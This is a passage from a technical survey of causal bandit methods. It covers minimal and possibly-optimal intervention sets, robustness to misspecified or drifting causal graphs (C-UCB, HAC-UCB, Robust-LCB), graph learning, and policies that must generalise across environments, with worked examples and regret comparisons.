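But the graph does not show that doing nothing is best. Suppose instead that Y = X + U and everything else stays the same. Leaving the system alone now earns 1, while forcing X to 1 earns 1.5 on average. Both models have the same graph, so a learner that knows only the graph has to try both options, though it can still rule out some of the others.

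### Redundant and dominated interventions

Some interventions are redundant. In the example, Z affects Y only through X, so a learner that sets X gains nothing by also setting Z. Lee and Bareinboim call a set of variables a minimal intervention set (MIS) if no smaller subset of it gives the same expected reward in every SCM that the graph allows. A set is minimal if each of its variables has a directed path to the reward that avoids the others in the set. The example has three such sets: {X}, {Z} and the empty set, which means not intervening. Considering only these sets reduces the nine arms to five.

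Other interventions are never better than some alternative. When the learner sets Z to z, X takes each value x with some probability, and

E[Y | do(Z = z)] = Σ_x E[Y | do(X = x)] P(x | do(Z = z))

The right-hand side is an average over settings of X, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Whatever the functions in the model are, the best setting of X is therefore at least as good as the best setting of Z, so the learner can ignore {Z}.

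A possibly-optimal minimal intervention set (POMIS) is an MIS whose best setting beats the best setting of every other MIS in at least one SCM that the graph allows. The example has two POMISs, the empty set and {X}, which leaves three arms. The empty set is best in the xor model, and {X} is best in the model with addition, provided that X copies Z with occasional errors. Without those errors, setting Z would do equally well.

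Which sets are POMISs depends on where the hidden confounders are. For the chain Z → X → Y, Lee and Bareinboim compare four cases:

| Hidden confounders | POMISs |
|---|---|
| None | {X} |
| Between Z and Y | the empty set, {X} |
| Between X and Y | {Z}, {X} |
| Between Z and Y, and between X and Y | the empty set, {Z}, {X} |

When a confounder U affects both X and Y, setting Z can be best because it influences X while still letting X respond to U. For example, if X = Z xor U and the reward is 1 whenever X equals U, setting Z to 0 always earns the reward, while setting X directly earns it only half the time.

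If no hidden confounder connects the reward with any of its direct or indirect causes, the reward's parents are the only POMIS, which agrees with the intuition that one should control the direct causes. With confounders, the parents are still a POMIS, but there may be others.

The farmer can't use this result, because the theory assumes that the learner can set any group of variables together, and she can control only one per season. All three of her variables are parents of the crop, so the only POMIS is the set of all three. Even a learner who can set any group may have too many interventions left to try. In the parallel bandit with 100 factors, the only POMIS has 2^100 settings.

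### The territory and its border

To find the POMISs of a larger graph, Lee and Bareinboim use two constructions. The minimal territory of the reward's confounders is the part of the graph in which an intervention might do harm by cutting a useful response to a hidden variable. The border consists of the variables just outside it. One builds them as follows:

1. Keep only the reward and the variables that affect it, directly or indirectly.
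2. Start the territory with the reward alone.
3. Add every variable that shares a hidden confounder with a member of the territory, and every variable that a member affects.
4. Repeat step 3 until there is nothing left to add.
5. The border is the set of variables outside the territory that have an arrow into it.

Take a graph from Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables*, with three variables besides the reward:

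A → C, B → C, A → Y, C → Y

A ↔ B, B ↔ Y

B joins the territory because it shares a confounder with Y, A because it shares one with B, and C because A and B affect it. The territory now contains every variable, so the border is empty.

To test whether a set is a POMIS, one deletes every arrow that points into its variables, since an intervention would cut those influences, and rebuilds the territory. The set is a POMIS exactly when the new border is the set itself. The empty set passes because no arrows are deleted and the border is empty. For {A}, the double-headed arrow between A and B is deleted. The territory is then Y, B and C, and the border is {A}, so {A} passes.

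Intervening on {B} removes both double-headed arrows, so the territory shrinks to Y alone and the border is {A, C} rather than {B}. {B} therefore fails the test, and the best joint setting of A and C is at least as good as the best setting of B. The set {A, C} passes, and none of the remaining sets does, so 7 of the 27 possible interventions are left.

The border is at least as good as anything further out, by the same averaging argument that eliminated Z. No hidden confounder connects the territory with the variables outside it, so the learner learns as much about the reward by observing a border variable at some value as by setting it to that value. This argument fails inside the territory, and Lee and Bareinboim prove that for any graph there is an SCM, similar to the xor model, in which every intervention inside the territory lowers the reward. The test therefore keeps exactly the sets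 that could be the only best one. It uses no probabilities, so the list is the same for every environment with the same graph, though the best arm may differ.

### What the shorter list saves

Lee and Bareinboim ran three simulations, each 300 times, in which standard bandit algorithms chose from four lists of arms. The table gives the number of arms on each list and the cumulative regret after 1,000 rounds in the first two simulations and 10,000 in the third.

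| Arms on the list | No hidden confounders | Z → X → Y, confounder between X and Y | Five variables, with confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings of POMISs | 4 arms, regret 3.0 | 4 arms, regret 16.1 | 16 arms, regret 91.4 |
| Settings of all MISs | 49 arms, regret 48.0 | 5 arms, regret 21.4 | 75 arms, regret 472.4 |
| All interventions | 81 arms, regret 72 | 9 arms, regret 42.9 | 243 arms, regret 1,469.0 |
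| All variables at once | 16 arms, regret 12 | 4 arms, regret 272.1 | 32 arms, regret 2,784.8 |

The learner that set all variables at once never played the best arm in the second and third simulations, because that arm was not among its options. In the second simulation, it had the same number of arms as the learner that used the POMISs, so the number of arms cannot explain the difference.

Among the lists that contain the best arm, regret was roughly proportional to the number of inferior arms. In the third simulation, the list of all interventions has 242 inferior arms and the POMIS list has 15. The ratio of these counts is 16.13, and the ratio of the regrets was 16.07.

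Duplicate arms also slow learning. The first simulation compared the POMIS list with the list that set all variables at once, and a quarter of the arms on each list were optimal. But the second list had four copies of the best arm, so the evidence for that arm was split among them. The learner with the POMIS list was choosing the best arm 95% of the time by round 20, and the other learner by round 66.

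All three simulations used artificial models and gave the learner the correct graph. They confirm that removing arms helps when the graph is right, but they don't show how often someone would know such a graph in practice.

### Variables that nobody can set

Doctors can measure cholesterol but cannot set it to a chosen value. Lee and Bareinboim consider a graph in which diet affects cholesterol, cholesterol affects heart failure, and a hidden confounder connects diet with heart failure. If doctors could set cholesterol, the POMISs would be the empty set and {cholesterol}. Diet is excluded only because setting cholesterol is always at least as good. When cholesterol cannot be set, changing the diet may be the best action, but deleting {cholesterol} from the list would leave only the option of doing nothing.

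The correct method is to remove cholesterol from the graph before looking for POMISs. A direct arrow from diet to heart failure replaces the path through cholesterol, and the hidden confounder stays. In this smaller graph, the POMISs are the empty set and {diet}. Lee and Bareinboim prove that this procedure, called latent projection, gives the correct POMISs for any graph and any set of variables that the learner cannot set.

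Park and Lee give an SCM with this graph that shows how much reward the mistake loses. The expected reward is 0.4375 for doing nothing, 0.525 for the best setting of the first variable (diet, in the example), and 0.55 for the best setting of the second, if setting it were possible. A learner that merely crossed out the second variable would lose 0.0875 per round forever.

The shorter list also combines well with the sharing of evidence between arms. In the diet example, a learner that leaves everything alone still learns what a change of diet would do, through a result known as the front-door formula:

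P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

Here x and x′ are diets, z is a cholesterol level and y is the outcome. The factor P(z | x) measures how diet changes cholesterol, and no confounder distorts this relation. The inner sum measures how cholesterol affects the outcome by comparing people on the same diet, which blocks the path through the confounder, and then averaging over diets.

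Lee and Bareinboim wrote an algorithm that searches for such formulas in any graph. When it finds several estimates of an arm's reward, their bandit learner combines them with the weights that give the smallest estimated variance. They tested the learner in 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each. In the diet graph, every possible arm is already on the POMIS list, so any gain must come from the shared evidence. Sharing evidence reduced the regret of Thompson sampling from 44.4 to 29.1. In the graph with A, B and C, where A cannot be set, the shorter list lowered the regret from 183.2 to 93.5, and shared evidence lowered it further to 50.3.

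The formulas help less when the best arm is so much better than the others that the learner finds it quickly anyway, or when the differences are small and there are few rounds. Park and Lee point out that an arm not worth playing for its own reward may still provide information about other arms. The POMIS list is therefore not necessarily the best list of experiments.

### Choosing a value after looking

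The interventions discussed so far set a variable to the same value for everyone. But a doctor usually looks at a patient's symptoms and test results before choosing a treatment. In *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits*, Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2025) study a learner that chooses one variable to control and then sets its value using a rule based on what it has observed. They assume there are no hidden confounders and that the learner sees at least everything that affects the chosen variable.

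If such a learner could control all the reward's parents at once, it would have no reason to try anything else. If it can control only one variable, it may do better to choose one further upstream. Suppose X0 affects X1, X1 affects both A1 and A2, and A1 and A2 are the parents of the reward Y. The reward may be high only for a particular combination of A1 and A2. Controlling A1 alone might not produce this combination, but controlling X1 can change both parents together. Controlling X0 is never better than controlling X1, because X0 affects the reward only through X1.

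Simoes and colleagues prove that the variables worth trying are the reward's parents and every variable that has directed paths to two different parents, where the two paths share only their starting point. Their algorithm finds all of these variables in time proportional to the size of the graph. The result depends on the learner being able to observe before it chooses a value. If it has to fix the value in advance, the ranking of the variables can differ.

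The method shortens the list of candidates most in large, sparse graphs. In random graphs with 500 variables, it kept on average 17% of the variables that affect the reward when each variable had about two connections, and 77% when each had about eleven. Simoes and colleagues also tested it on graphs from a public collection of models of real systems, which tend to be sparse, and it removed over 90% of the candidates in some of the largest. When they ran a UCB learner on three of the smaller models, it found good variables to control sooner with the shorter list.

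There is no complete test yet for learners that can control several variables by rules, possibly with hidden confounders. In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim found ways to compare some combinations of variables to control and variables to observe, but they did not fully describe which combinations could be best.

### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

Observational records usually don't determine a single causal graph. Suppose that A and B are both related to the reward Y and to each other, but become independent once one knows Y. Three graphs fit this pattern:

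A → Y → B

A ← Y → B

A ← Y ← B

A fourth graph, A → Y ← B, does not fit, because it would make A and B independent until we condition on Y. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and observational data cannot distinguish them without further assumptions.

In this example the learner knows that at most one of A and B affects the reward, but not which one, if either, so it never needs to set both. It still has to keep the option of setting neither, because a hidden confounder might connect the reward with its cause. If A and B have two values each, five of the nine arms remain.

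Park and Lee turn this reasoning into a general method that keeps every set that is a POMIS for at least one member of the class. The resulting list contains an optimal action whichever graph is the true one. Their work corrects a 2025 paper by Park and colleagues, whose graphical test accepted some sets it should have rejected, and replaces that paper's experiments.

The new experiments used six artificial models, with 100 runs of 50,000 rounds for each combination of model, algorithm and list. In one model with ten variables, the method reduced 19,683 arms to 54, and the regret of Thompson sampling fell from 4,929.9 to 31.0. In another model, the list shrank from 2,187 arms to 211, but the regret of a UCB algorithm fell only from 4,194.8 to 3,745.7. A list of 627 arms, which left out redundant sets but kept dominated ones, did slightly worse in that model than the full list, so fewer arms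 don't guarantee lower regret within a limited number of rounds. The learner also received the correct equivalence class, whereas a class estimated from limited data could contain errors.

A 2025 paper extended the territory and border to problems with several rewards, but its method keeps some sets that can never be optimal. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) shows this and gives a new test that removes those sets.

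Comparing arms in pairs is also not enough when there are two rewards. In one of the paper's examples, the two settings of a variable earn (0, 1) and (0.5, 0), and leaving it alone earns (0.25, 0.25). Each setting is better than leaving the variable alone on one reward and worse on the other. But a learner that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two settings earns (0.25, 0.5) on average, which is as good as leaving the variable alone on the first reward and better on the second.

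### Using one's own intention as evidence

In the xor example, the natural value of X reveals the hidden variable U. A learner that could see this value before acting could infer U and still choose its own action. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl had already studied such a case in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), where the natural value is the action the learner intends to take.

In the example of the casino with two machines, gamblers win 15% of the time if they follow their inclination and 30% if someone else assigns the machine. Suppose half of all gamblers are drawn to each machine. When the casino assigns machines at random, half of the people on the first machine were already drawn to it, and they win 15% of the time. For the average to be 30%, the other half must win 45% of the time. The same holds for the second machine. A gambler should therefore notice which machine they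 are drawn to and play the other one.

Compared with a gambler who does this, a learner that ignores the inclination loses 0.15 wins per round, or 1,500 over 10,000 rounds. The better rule is to choose the action a that maximizes

E[Y_a | intended action = x]

where Y_a is the reward that the gambler would receive from action a. This treats the intention as a context, so the problem becomes a contextual bandit.

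*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a version of Thompson sampling that learns these values by keeping a separate belief for each pair of intended and actual actions. When the two actions match, it can start from records of gamblers who followed their inclination, because those records show the rewards for exactly these pairs. It learns about the other pairs by trying them.

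The method works only if the hidden factors influence the intention and the learner can record the intention before acting. A doctor's first impression of a patient may meet both conditions, but a program that picks its actions at random has no informative intention to record. Asking a person in every round may also be impractical. In their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues therefore extend the approach to a learner with a limit on how often it can use human input. Their version also covers problems in which each action changes the situation the learner faces next.

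## What if the causal model is wrong, unknown or drifting?

The savings in the last two sections depend on a correct causal graph. Many also depend on knowing how often each arm produces each value of the variables that affect the reward. But an expert may have left an arrow out of the graph, or the graph may be unknown. The system may also change while the learner is running trials.

### How a missing arrow misleads C-UCB

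C-UCB estimates the value of an arm a by taking the average reward for each value z of an observed variable Z, weighting it by P(z | a), and summing. This is valid only if Z accounts for the arm's whole effect on the reward. *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits* (Bilodeau, Wang and Roy, 2022) proves that when Z does not, C-UCB's cumulative regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, the worst possible rate.

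Suppose a clinic compares two treatments and measures each patient's blood pressure afterward:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of normal blood pressure | 50% | 80% |
| Recovery if blood pressure is normal | 90% | 60% |
| Recovery if blood pressure is high | 50% | 20% |
| Recovery overall | 70% | 52% |

Treatment A is better because it also helps in a way unrelated to blood pressure. C-UCB assumes there is no such effect, so it pools the patients from both treatments. Whatever the mix of patients, the pooled recovery rate is between 60% and 90% for normal blood pressure and between 20% and 50% for high blood pressure. Normal blood pressure therefore always looks better, so C-UCB favors treatment B, which produces it more often.

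Once its estimates settle, the learner gives almost everyone treatment B. The pooled rates then approach 60% and 20%, which would imply a 40% recovery rate for treatment A, while the true rate is 70%. The learner does not correct this error because it has stopped trying A and keeps no separate average for it. It loses 0.18 recoveries per round, or about 1,800 over 10,000 rounds.

Bilodeau and colleagues construct an environment like this for any number of arms, in which C-UCB loses at least 1/120 per round in the long run. This holds even if C-UCB is given the exact P(z | a), and for any size of bonus. The 1/120 is specific to their construction and is neither a typical loss nor an upper limit.

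Bilodeau and colleagues trace the failure to ruling out actions "via assumption rather than data". Ordinary UCB avoids it because an arm's bonus stays large until the learner has tried that arm. C-UCB assigns bonuses to values of Z instead, so rounds with treatment B also reduce the apparent uncertainty about treatment A. The proof also covers causal Thompson sampling with small changes. They expect the parallel bandit algorithm to have the same weakness, but that would need a separate proof.

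### The conditionally benign property

C-UCB's guarantee needs less than a full causal graph. Bilodeau and colleagues call an environment conditionally benign if the reward has the same distribution given Z under every arm:

P(Y | Z = z, arm a) = P(Y | Z = z, arm b) for all arms a and b and every value z

The clinic violates this property, because patients with normal blood pressure recover 90% of the time on one treatment and 60% on the other. The definition uses no causal terms and resembles the invariance across environments that later sections discuss. If the learner can use every intervention, including leaving the system alone, a graph guarantees the property exactly when Z d-separates the action from the reward.

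A weaker condition is enough if the learner always intervenes. In the earlier example of diet, cholesterol and heart failure, a hidden confounder connects diet with heart failure. When people choose their own diets, the choice carries information about the confounder, so diet helps predict heart failure even among people with the same cholesterol level. Assigning diets breaks that link, so the distribution of heart failure at each cholesterol level is the same for every assigned diet. C-UCB is therefore reliable for choosing among assigned diets. But leaving people alone can be the best action in this graph, so a learner that drops this option to satisfy the condition may lose its best arm.

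If a hidden confounder affects both Z and the reward, Z is a collider between the action and the confounder. Among rounds with the same z, the action then carries information about the confounder and so about the reward, a problem that dropping an arm does not solve.

### Testing the assumption during the run

The clinic's mistake would be easy to find if the learner also recorded how patients on treatment A actually did. Bilodeau and colleagues use this idea in HAC-UCB (hypothesis-tested adaptive causal UCB), which works as follows:

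1. Play all arms equally often for about 4√T rounds in total. Estimate P(z | a) from these rounds, and discard the probabilities supplied in advance if they are too far off.
2. Play all arms equally often for about another √T rounds.
3. Before each later round, compute two optimistic values for every arm, one from its own rewards, as in UCB, and one from the pooled averages, as in C-UCB.
4. If the two values agree for every arm within a margin of error, play the arm C-UCB would choose. If they disagree for any arm, switch to UCB for the rest of the run.

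In the clinic, treatment A's own average stays near 70% while its pooled value falls toward 40%, and the gap becomes clear if the run is long enough.

In a conditionally benign environment, HAC-UCB's regret is of order √(|Z|T), like C-UCB's, where |Z| is the number of values of Z. In any other environment, its regret is at most of order √(|A||Z|) × T^(3/4), where |A| is the number of arms. Both bounds omit logarithmic factors. The exponent 3/4 arises because the margin of error shrinks only as fast as T^(−1/4). A loss of that size per round can go undetected, and over T rounds it adds up to T^(3/4).

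Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that if an algorithm keeps its regret at order √(|A|T) in every environment, as the best ordinary bandit algorithms do, then its regret is at least of that order in some conditionally benign environment. In that environment, the algorithm gains nothing from the causal structure, even if it knows P(z | a).

The reason is roughly as follows. Let R_benign be the most regret a learner can have in benign environments and R_worst the most it can have in any environment. Take a benign environment where every arm but one is worse than the best by Δ. The learner can play the inferior arms at most R_benign/Δ times in total, so it plays at least one of them no more than about R_benign/(|A|Δ) times. Now suppose this arm also has a direct effect of 2Δ on the reward that does not pass through Z, which makes it the best arm. The learner can discover this only by playing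 the arm about 1/Δ² times, and if it does not, it loses about Δ in nearly every round. To rule out a total loss above R_worst, it must be able to detect effects of about Δ = R_worst/T. It therefore needs R_benign/(|A|Δ) to be at least 1/Δ², which gives

R_benign × R_worst ≥ |A| × T

up to a constant. Liu, Attias and Roy proved this general form in *The Pareto Optimal Frontier of Adaptivity*. They also showed that an algorithm can reach any point on this curve, up to logarithms, as long as R_benign is at least √(|Z|T) and R_worst at least √(|A|T). This settled a question that Bilodeau and colleagues had left open, because HAC-UCB turned out not to be on the curve.

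The better algorithm uses dynamic balancing, a general method for combining bandit algorithms that Cutkosky and colleagues published in 2021. It alternates between C-UCB and UCB according to the regret each is supposed to have. If the rewards from one are too low to be consistent with its supposed regret, the algorithm suspends it but can bring it back later. HAC-UCB instead uses C-UCB until the test fails and then never returns to it.

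With 100 arms, four values of Z and a million rounds, the bounds compare as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Algorithm | Conditionally benign | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| C-UCB | 2,000 | proportional to T |
| HAC-UCB | 2,000 | 632,000 |
| Dynamic balancing | 2,000 | 50,000 |

Protecting a learner against a wrong assumption, while keeping the full benefit of a correct one, therefore makes its regret five times UCB's in the worst case. With its constants included, HAC-UCB's worst-case bound would exceed a million, so it would guarantee nothing for a run of this length.

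Bilodeau and colleagues ran simulations with 20 arms and two values of Z. In a benign environment, HAC-UCB did as well as C-UCB, and both had much less regret than UCB. In a second environment, built like the one in their proof, C-UCB's regret grew linearly, while HAC-UCB switched and did better, though not as well as UCB. Corral, an older method for combining bandit algorithms, did worse than UCB in the benign environment and worse than HAC-UCB in long runs of the second. The simulations cover only these two environments, one at each extreme. They also lasted at most 5,000 rounds, and HAC-UCB's theorem requires at least 10,000 with 20 arms, so they support the method where its guarantee does not apply.

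Even if the graph is right, the probabilities P(z | a) may be wrong. Each arm has a total error in these probabilities, summed over all values of Z, and ε is the largest of these totals. Bilodeau and colleagues show that C-UCB keeps its rate in a benign environment if ε is at most √(|Z|/T). Liu and colleagues show that once ε is of order √(|A|/T), no algorithm is guaranteed to beat the ordinary rate. With four values of Z, 400 arms and 10,000 rounds, these thresholds are 0.02 and 0.2, ignoring constants. A company that estimates P(z | a) from old records would need a lot of data for each arm to get ε below 0.02.

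### Learning the whole graph

If the causal graph is unknown, the learner can try to discover it during the trials. How much of the graph it needs depends on the interventions. If it can fix the values of all the reward's parents and there are no hidden confounders, it only needs to identify those parents. Soft interventions change how a variable responds to its causes but leave the influence of everything upstream intact, so the learner needs the relations along every path to the reward.

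In *Linear Causal Bandits*, Yan and Tajer (2024) solve this harder problem for linear models, where each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. The learner knows the number of variables N and the largest number of parents d, but not the arrows or weights. It first leaves the system alone in some rounds and intervenes on one variable at a time in others. If intervening on variable i shifts the average of variable j by more than a threshold, the learner records j as a descendant of i. It then uses Lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero, to select each variable's parents from among its ancestors. With high probability, the result includes every true parent, but it can contain up to κ times too many.

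In the second stage the learner estimates the weights and drops interventions that look clearly inferior. With L as the length of the longest causal path, its regret is at most of order

(κd)^(L − 1/2) × √T + d + RN

up to logarithms. With a known graph the bound is d^(L − 1/2) × √T, and no algorithm can guarantee better than order d^(L − 3/2) × √T. Not knowing the graph therefore adds a cost of d + RN that does not grow with T, and multiplies the main term by κ^(L − 1/2). The number R equals m²/η², where m limits the size of the variables and η is the smallest shift an intervention causes in any descendant. If η is a tenth of m, then R = 100, and a system of 50 variables adds about 5,000 to the regret bound before constants.

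Yan and Tajer treat κ as a constant, but by their formula it is at least 9, so κ^(L − 1/2) is at least 243 for paths of length three. The learner may do much better in practice, since Lasso need not select so many false parents. The guarantee also fails if an intervention affects a variable through two paths whose effects cancel, because the variable's average does not shift and the learner misses the connection.

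### Finding only the reward's parents

Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning*, look for the reward's parents and ignore the rest of the graph. They assume that there are no hidden confounders and that the learner can fix the values of variables. For a reward with a single parent, their algorithm, RAPS, works like a guessing game:

1. Pick a variable at random from the remaining candidates, and set it to different values to see which other variables respond.
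2. If the reward responds too, the parent is either this variable or one of its descendants, so discard all other candidates.
3. If the reward does not respond, discard the variable and all its descendants.
4. Repeat until only one possibility is left.

Konobeev and colleagues derive the exact average number of variables the learner has to test. In a chain of 100 variables where the 50th is the parent, the average is about 9. With no arrows between the variables, it is 50.5, because each test eliminates only one candidate. They also prove that no method that intervenes on one variable at a time can do better in general.

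If the reward has p parents, the learner finds them one by one, holding those it has already found at fixed values. It then runs UCB on the K^p settings of the parents, where K is the number of values per variable, instead of on all K^n settings of n variables. The search adds regret of up to order

(1/s²) × K^(p + 1) × (average number of variables tested) × log(nK^n/δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of error and s is the smallest effect the learner has to detect. If s falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound grows a hundredfold, which Konobeev and colleagues consider the main limitation of their method. The last factor is also larger than it looks, because the logarithm of K^n grows in proportion to n.

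Without a minimum effect size on the reward, no learner can improve on the ordinary worst-case regret rate, which is of order √(nKT) for n variables with K values each over T rounds. Konobeev and colleagues cite a 2021 proof of this by Lu, Meisami and Tewari for rewards with a single parent.

### When learning the graph does not pay

Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026), in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, ask whether the learner should look for the parents at all. Their results cover a specific class of problems:

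- There are no hidden variables.
- An action fixes the values of at most m of the n variables, each of which has ℓ possible values.
- Nothing limits how the variables depend on their parents, so the model need not be linear.
- The measure of performance is cumulative regret in the worst case.

Their first theorem shows that finding the reward's parents can conflict with earning rewards. In the simplest version of their example, every variable is 0 by default, and setting X1 to 1 also sets all the others to 1. The reward depends only on X1. Once the learner sets X1 to 1, it has found the best action, but it cannot tell whether the reward comes from X1 or from one of the variables X1 changed. To find out, it would have to set those variables one at a time and earn nothing in those rounds.

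More generally, if the probability of misidentifying the parents falls as fast as exp(−T^α), regret must be at least of order T^α in some of these problems. This conflict is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because regret of order √T is normal anyway and the theorem implies extra regret only when α is above 1/2. With α = 1/2 and 10,000 rounds, the probability of error would be around e^(−100), far lower than anyone needs. The paper also describes the example as deliberately degenerate. If every variable sometimes took other values by chance, the learner would get some information about the parents even while playing the best action.

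The case against graph learning relies more on their second result. Suppose the learner can set all n variables at once and knows that the reward has k parents, but not which ones. Any action that gives those k variables their best values is optimal, whatever it does to the others, so at least one in ℓ^k of all full settings is optimal. The learner can pick a random sample of about ℓ^k × ln √T settings and run UCB on those.

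Twenty two-valued variables have over a million full settings, but with three parents at least one setting in eight is optimal. For 10,000 rounds the learner samples 37 settings, and the chance that it misses every optimal one is at most 0.7%. A learner that knew the parents would need eight arms. Both learners have regret of order √(ℓ^k T), up to logarithmic factors, so knowing the parents does not improve the rate.

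Knowing the parents does help if the learner can set only some of the variables. If m is at least k, not knowing them increases the number of arms by a factor of C(n, k)/C(m, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of n. If the learner can set only 10 of the 20 variables, the factor is 9.5, so regret is about three times what it would be with known parents. Knowing the arrows among the other variables, but not which ones affect the reward, still improves the worst-case rate by at most logarithmic factors, provided that ℓ is not small compared with k.

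A learner that also does not know k has to compromise, much as it does when it is unsure whether its environment is benign. If it can set all the variables, the product of its worst-case regrets for k1 parents and for k2 > k1 parents is at least of order T × ℓ^k2. With two-valued variables, a learner that achieves the best rate for one parent therefore has at least about four times the best possible regret for five parents.

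In experiments on random graphs with one parent, practical versions of these algorithms had up to 20 times less regret than RAPS and ordinary UCB. The version for a known number of parents counted each round as evidence for every other action whose settings matched that round. The version for an unknown number, which works in phases, reused data from earlier phases and chose the arms with the highest averages so far instead of a random sample. The theorems do not cover these changes, and according to the paper, counting a round as evidence for other actions can cause high regret in some problems. Ordinary UCB was also very easy to beat in one setting, which had more than 20,000 arms and only 10,000 rounds, too few to try every arm once.

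These results are consistent with the work of Yan and Tajer, who assume linear models and soft interventions, so what the learner finds out about one mechanism helps it predict the effects of many interventions. Shahverdikondori and colleagues likewise suggest looking for realistic assumptions about the distributions, since knowing the graph alone improves the worst-case rate so little. With hidden confounders, the best action may not be to set the reward's parents. For that case, Shahverdikondori and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu that a learner can find all the POMISs by discovering only part of the graph.

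### When the model drifts during the run

A learner may start with the right graph and still receive misleading data because the system temporarily changes. In *Robust Causal Bandits for Linear Models*, Yan and colleagues study linear models whose weights depart from their normal values in some rounds while the graph stays the same. They measure regret against the intervention that is best under the normal weights.

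The number C measures the total deviation. For each variable, one adds up the size of the deviations in its incoming weights over all rounds, and C is the largest of these totals. If a single weight is off by 0.5 in 40 rounds and no other weight deviates, C is 20.

An algorithm designed for a fixed model can lose its guarantee after very few deviations. Yan and colleagues examined LinSEM-UCB, an earlier algorithm for linear causal bandits, whose confidence intervals have to widen in proportion to C to allow for deviations. The widening compounds along the causal path, so the regret bound grows with C^L × √T. The bound reaches order T when C is about T^(1/(2L)), which is less than 7 for 100,000 rounds and paths of length three. Yan and colleagues conclude in their abstract that six deviations are enough to make regret linear, but the calculation shows only that the bound no longer guarantees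 sublinear regret.

Their own algorithm, Robust-LCB, limits how much any one round can affect the estimates. When it estimates a variable's weights by regression, it gives each round a weight of

the smaller of 1/C and 1/(C × b)

where b is large if the values of the variable's parents are unlike those in earlier rounds. Such rounds have the most influence on a regression, so a deviation in one of them would do the most damage. Yan and colleagues describe this as filtering out abnormal samples. But the weight does not depend on whether the variable itself behaved abnormally, so the method reduces the influence of good and bad rounds alike.

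The first regret bound for Robust-LCB was of order d^(L − 1/2) × (√(NT) + NC). Yan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Bound for Robust Causal Bandits with Linear Models*, removed the dependence on the number of variables:

d^(L − 1/2) × (√T + C)

Regret therefore grows linearly with deviation, but stays at a √T rate as long as C is at most √T. With 100 variables, 100,000 rounds and C = 1,000, the expression in brackets is about 103,000 in the old bound and 1,300 in the new one.

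No algorithm can avoid the linear dependence on C. To prove this, Yan and colleagues consider two systems with opposite best actions. For the first C rounds, the deviations cut the reward off from its causes, so the learner sees only noise and can only guess. In one of the two systems, it therefore chooses wrongly in at least half of those rounds on average.

Simulations on three small graphs suggest that the older methods fail in practice. The deviations came at the start of each run and made a wrong action look best. Over 40,000 rounds, LinSEM-UCB and ordinary UCB did slightly better than Robust-LCB when there was almost no deviation, but both began to fail at about C = 15. On the largest graph, their regret was close to the worst possible by C = 200. Robust-LCB's regret grew more slowly than C. However, the conditions were deliberately hostile, and Robust-LCB was given the correct value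 of C. An upper limit on C would also work, but the regret bound then depends on that limit, so setting it high to be safe weakens the guarantee.

The method also assumes that the system keeps returning to normal. If one weight changes by 0.5 halfway through the run and never changes back, C is T/4 and the regret bound grows in proportion to T. Comparing the learner with the action that was best under the old weights also stops making sense. For such cases, Yan and colleagues suggest dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best action at each point in time, but they leave permanent changes to future work.

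## How can a policy hold up in environments it has never seen?

A learner that is still running trials can notice a change in the system and adjust to it. But a hospital that adopts a treatment rule from elsewhere needs the rule to work from the first patient, so the rule's developers must judge from other hospitals' records which patterns will hold in the new one. Saengkyongam and colleagues formulate this problem as a multi-environment contextual bandit. Their policy uses only context variables whose relation to the reward is the same in every environment. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other policy has a higher robust value.

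### Records from several environments

As in the family of SCMs introduced earlier, the learner observes only the part X of the context and not the part U, and environments can change the context but not the function that produces the reward. The learner cannot run trials and has only a log of rounds in which another policy, the logging policy, chose the actions. For each round, the log contains the observed context, the action, the reward, the environment and the logging policy's probability of choosing each action. The learner can estimate these probabilities if they were not recorded. The log covers only some of the environments in the set ℰ, but the goal is to find the policy with the highest robust value over the whole set.

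Unlike in most causal bandits, the learner does not know the causal graph. The hidden confounding also differs from that in the clinic example, where unrecorded age affected both the treatment and the recovery. Here the log contains everything the logging policy used, so hidden variables can affect its choices only through X. But a hidden variable can still affect both the context and the reward, as when a gene influences both a blood test result and the response to a drug.

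The framework also assumes that every context can occur in every environment. A new hospital may have more elderly patients than the earlier hospitals, but the earlier data must already include some elderly patients.

### When pooling the data is enough

The simplest approach is to merge all the records, ignore the environment labels and learn the best policy. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that this gives the highest possible robust value if the observed context accounts for the environment's whole influence on the reward, as it does when the learner observes every relevant variable. Let

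Q_e(x, a) = the expected reward of action a in environment e when the context is x

If X accounts for the environment's whole influence, Q_e(x, a) is the same for every e. The best action for a given x is then the same in every hospital. A policy that takes this action for each x has the highest expected reward in every environment, including the worst one.

Suppose a drug cures 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, while an alternative cures 60% of both. The best rule is to give the drug to the young and the alternative to the old. This rule cures 78% of patients at a hospital where nine in ten are young and 62% where one in ten is, and no other rule does better at either hospital. Knowledge of causes adds nothing here, and with enough data, one hospital's records would be sufficient to find the rule.

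The argument requires that the policy can choose an action for each context separately. If each hospital had to give all its patients the same treatment, the drug would be better at the first hospital (76% against 60%) and the alternative would be better at the second (60% against 44%).

Hidden variables don't always make pooling fail. An unrecorded gene that affects only recovery acts like random noise. The trouble starts when a hidden variable affects both the reward and an observed variable that the environment also changes:

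e → X1 ← U → Y

X1 is a collider on this path, so conditioning on X1 opens it. The same value of X1 is then evidence for different values of U in different environments, so Q_e(x, a) depends on e, and the best action for a given context can change between environments.

### What an unstable clue is worth

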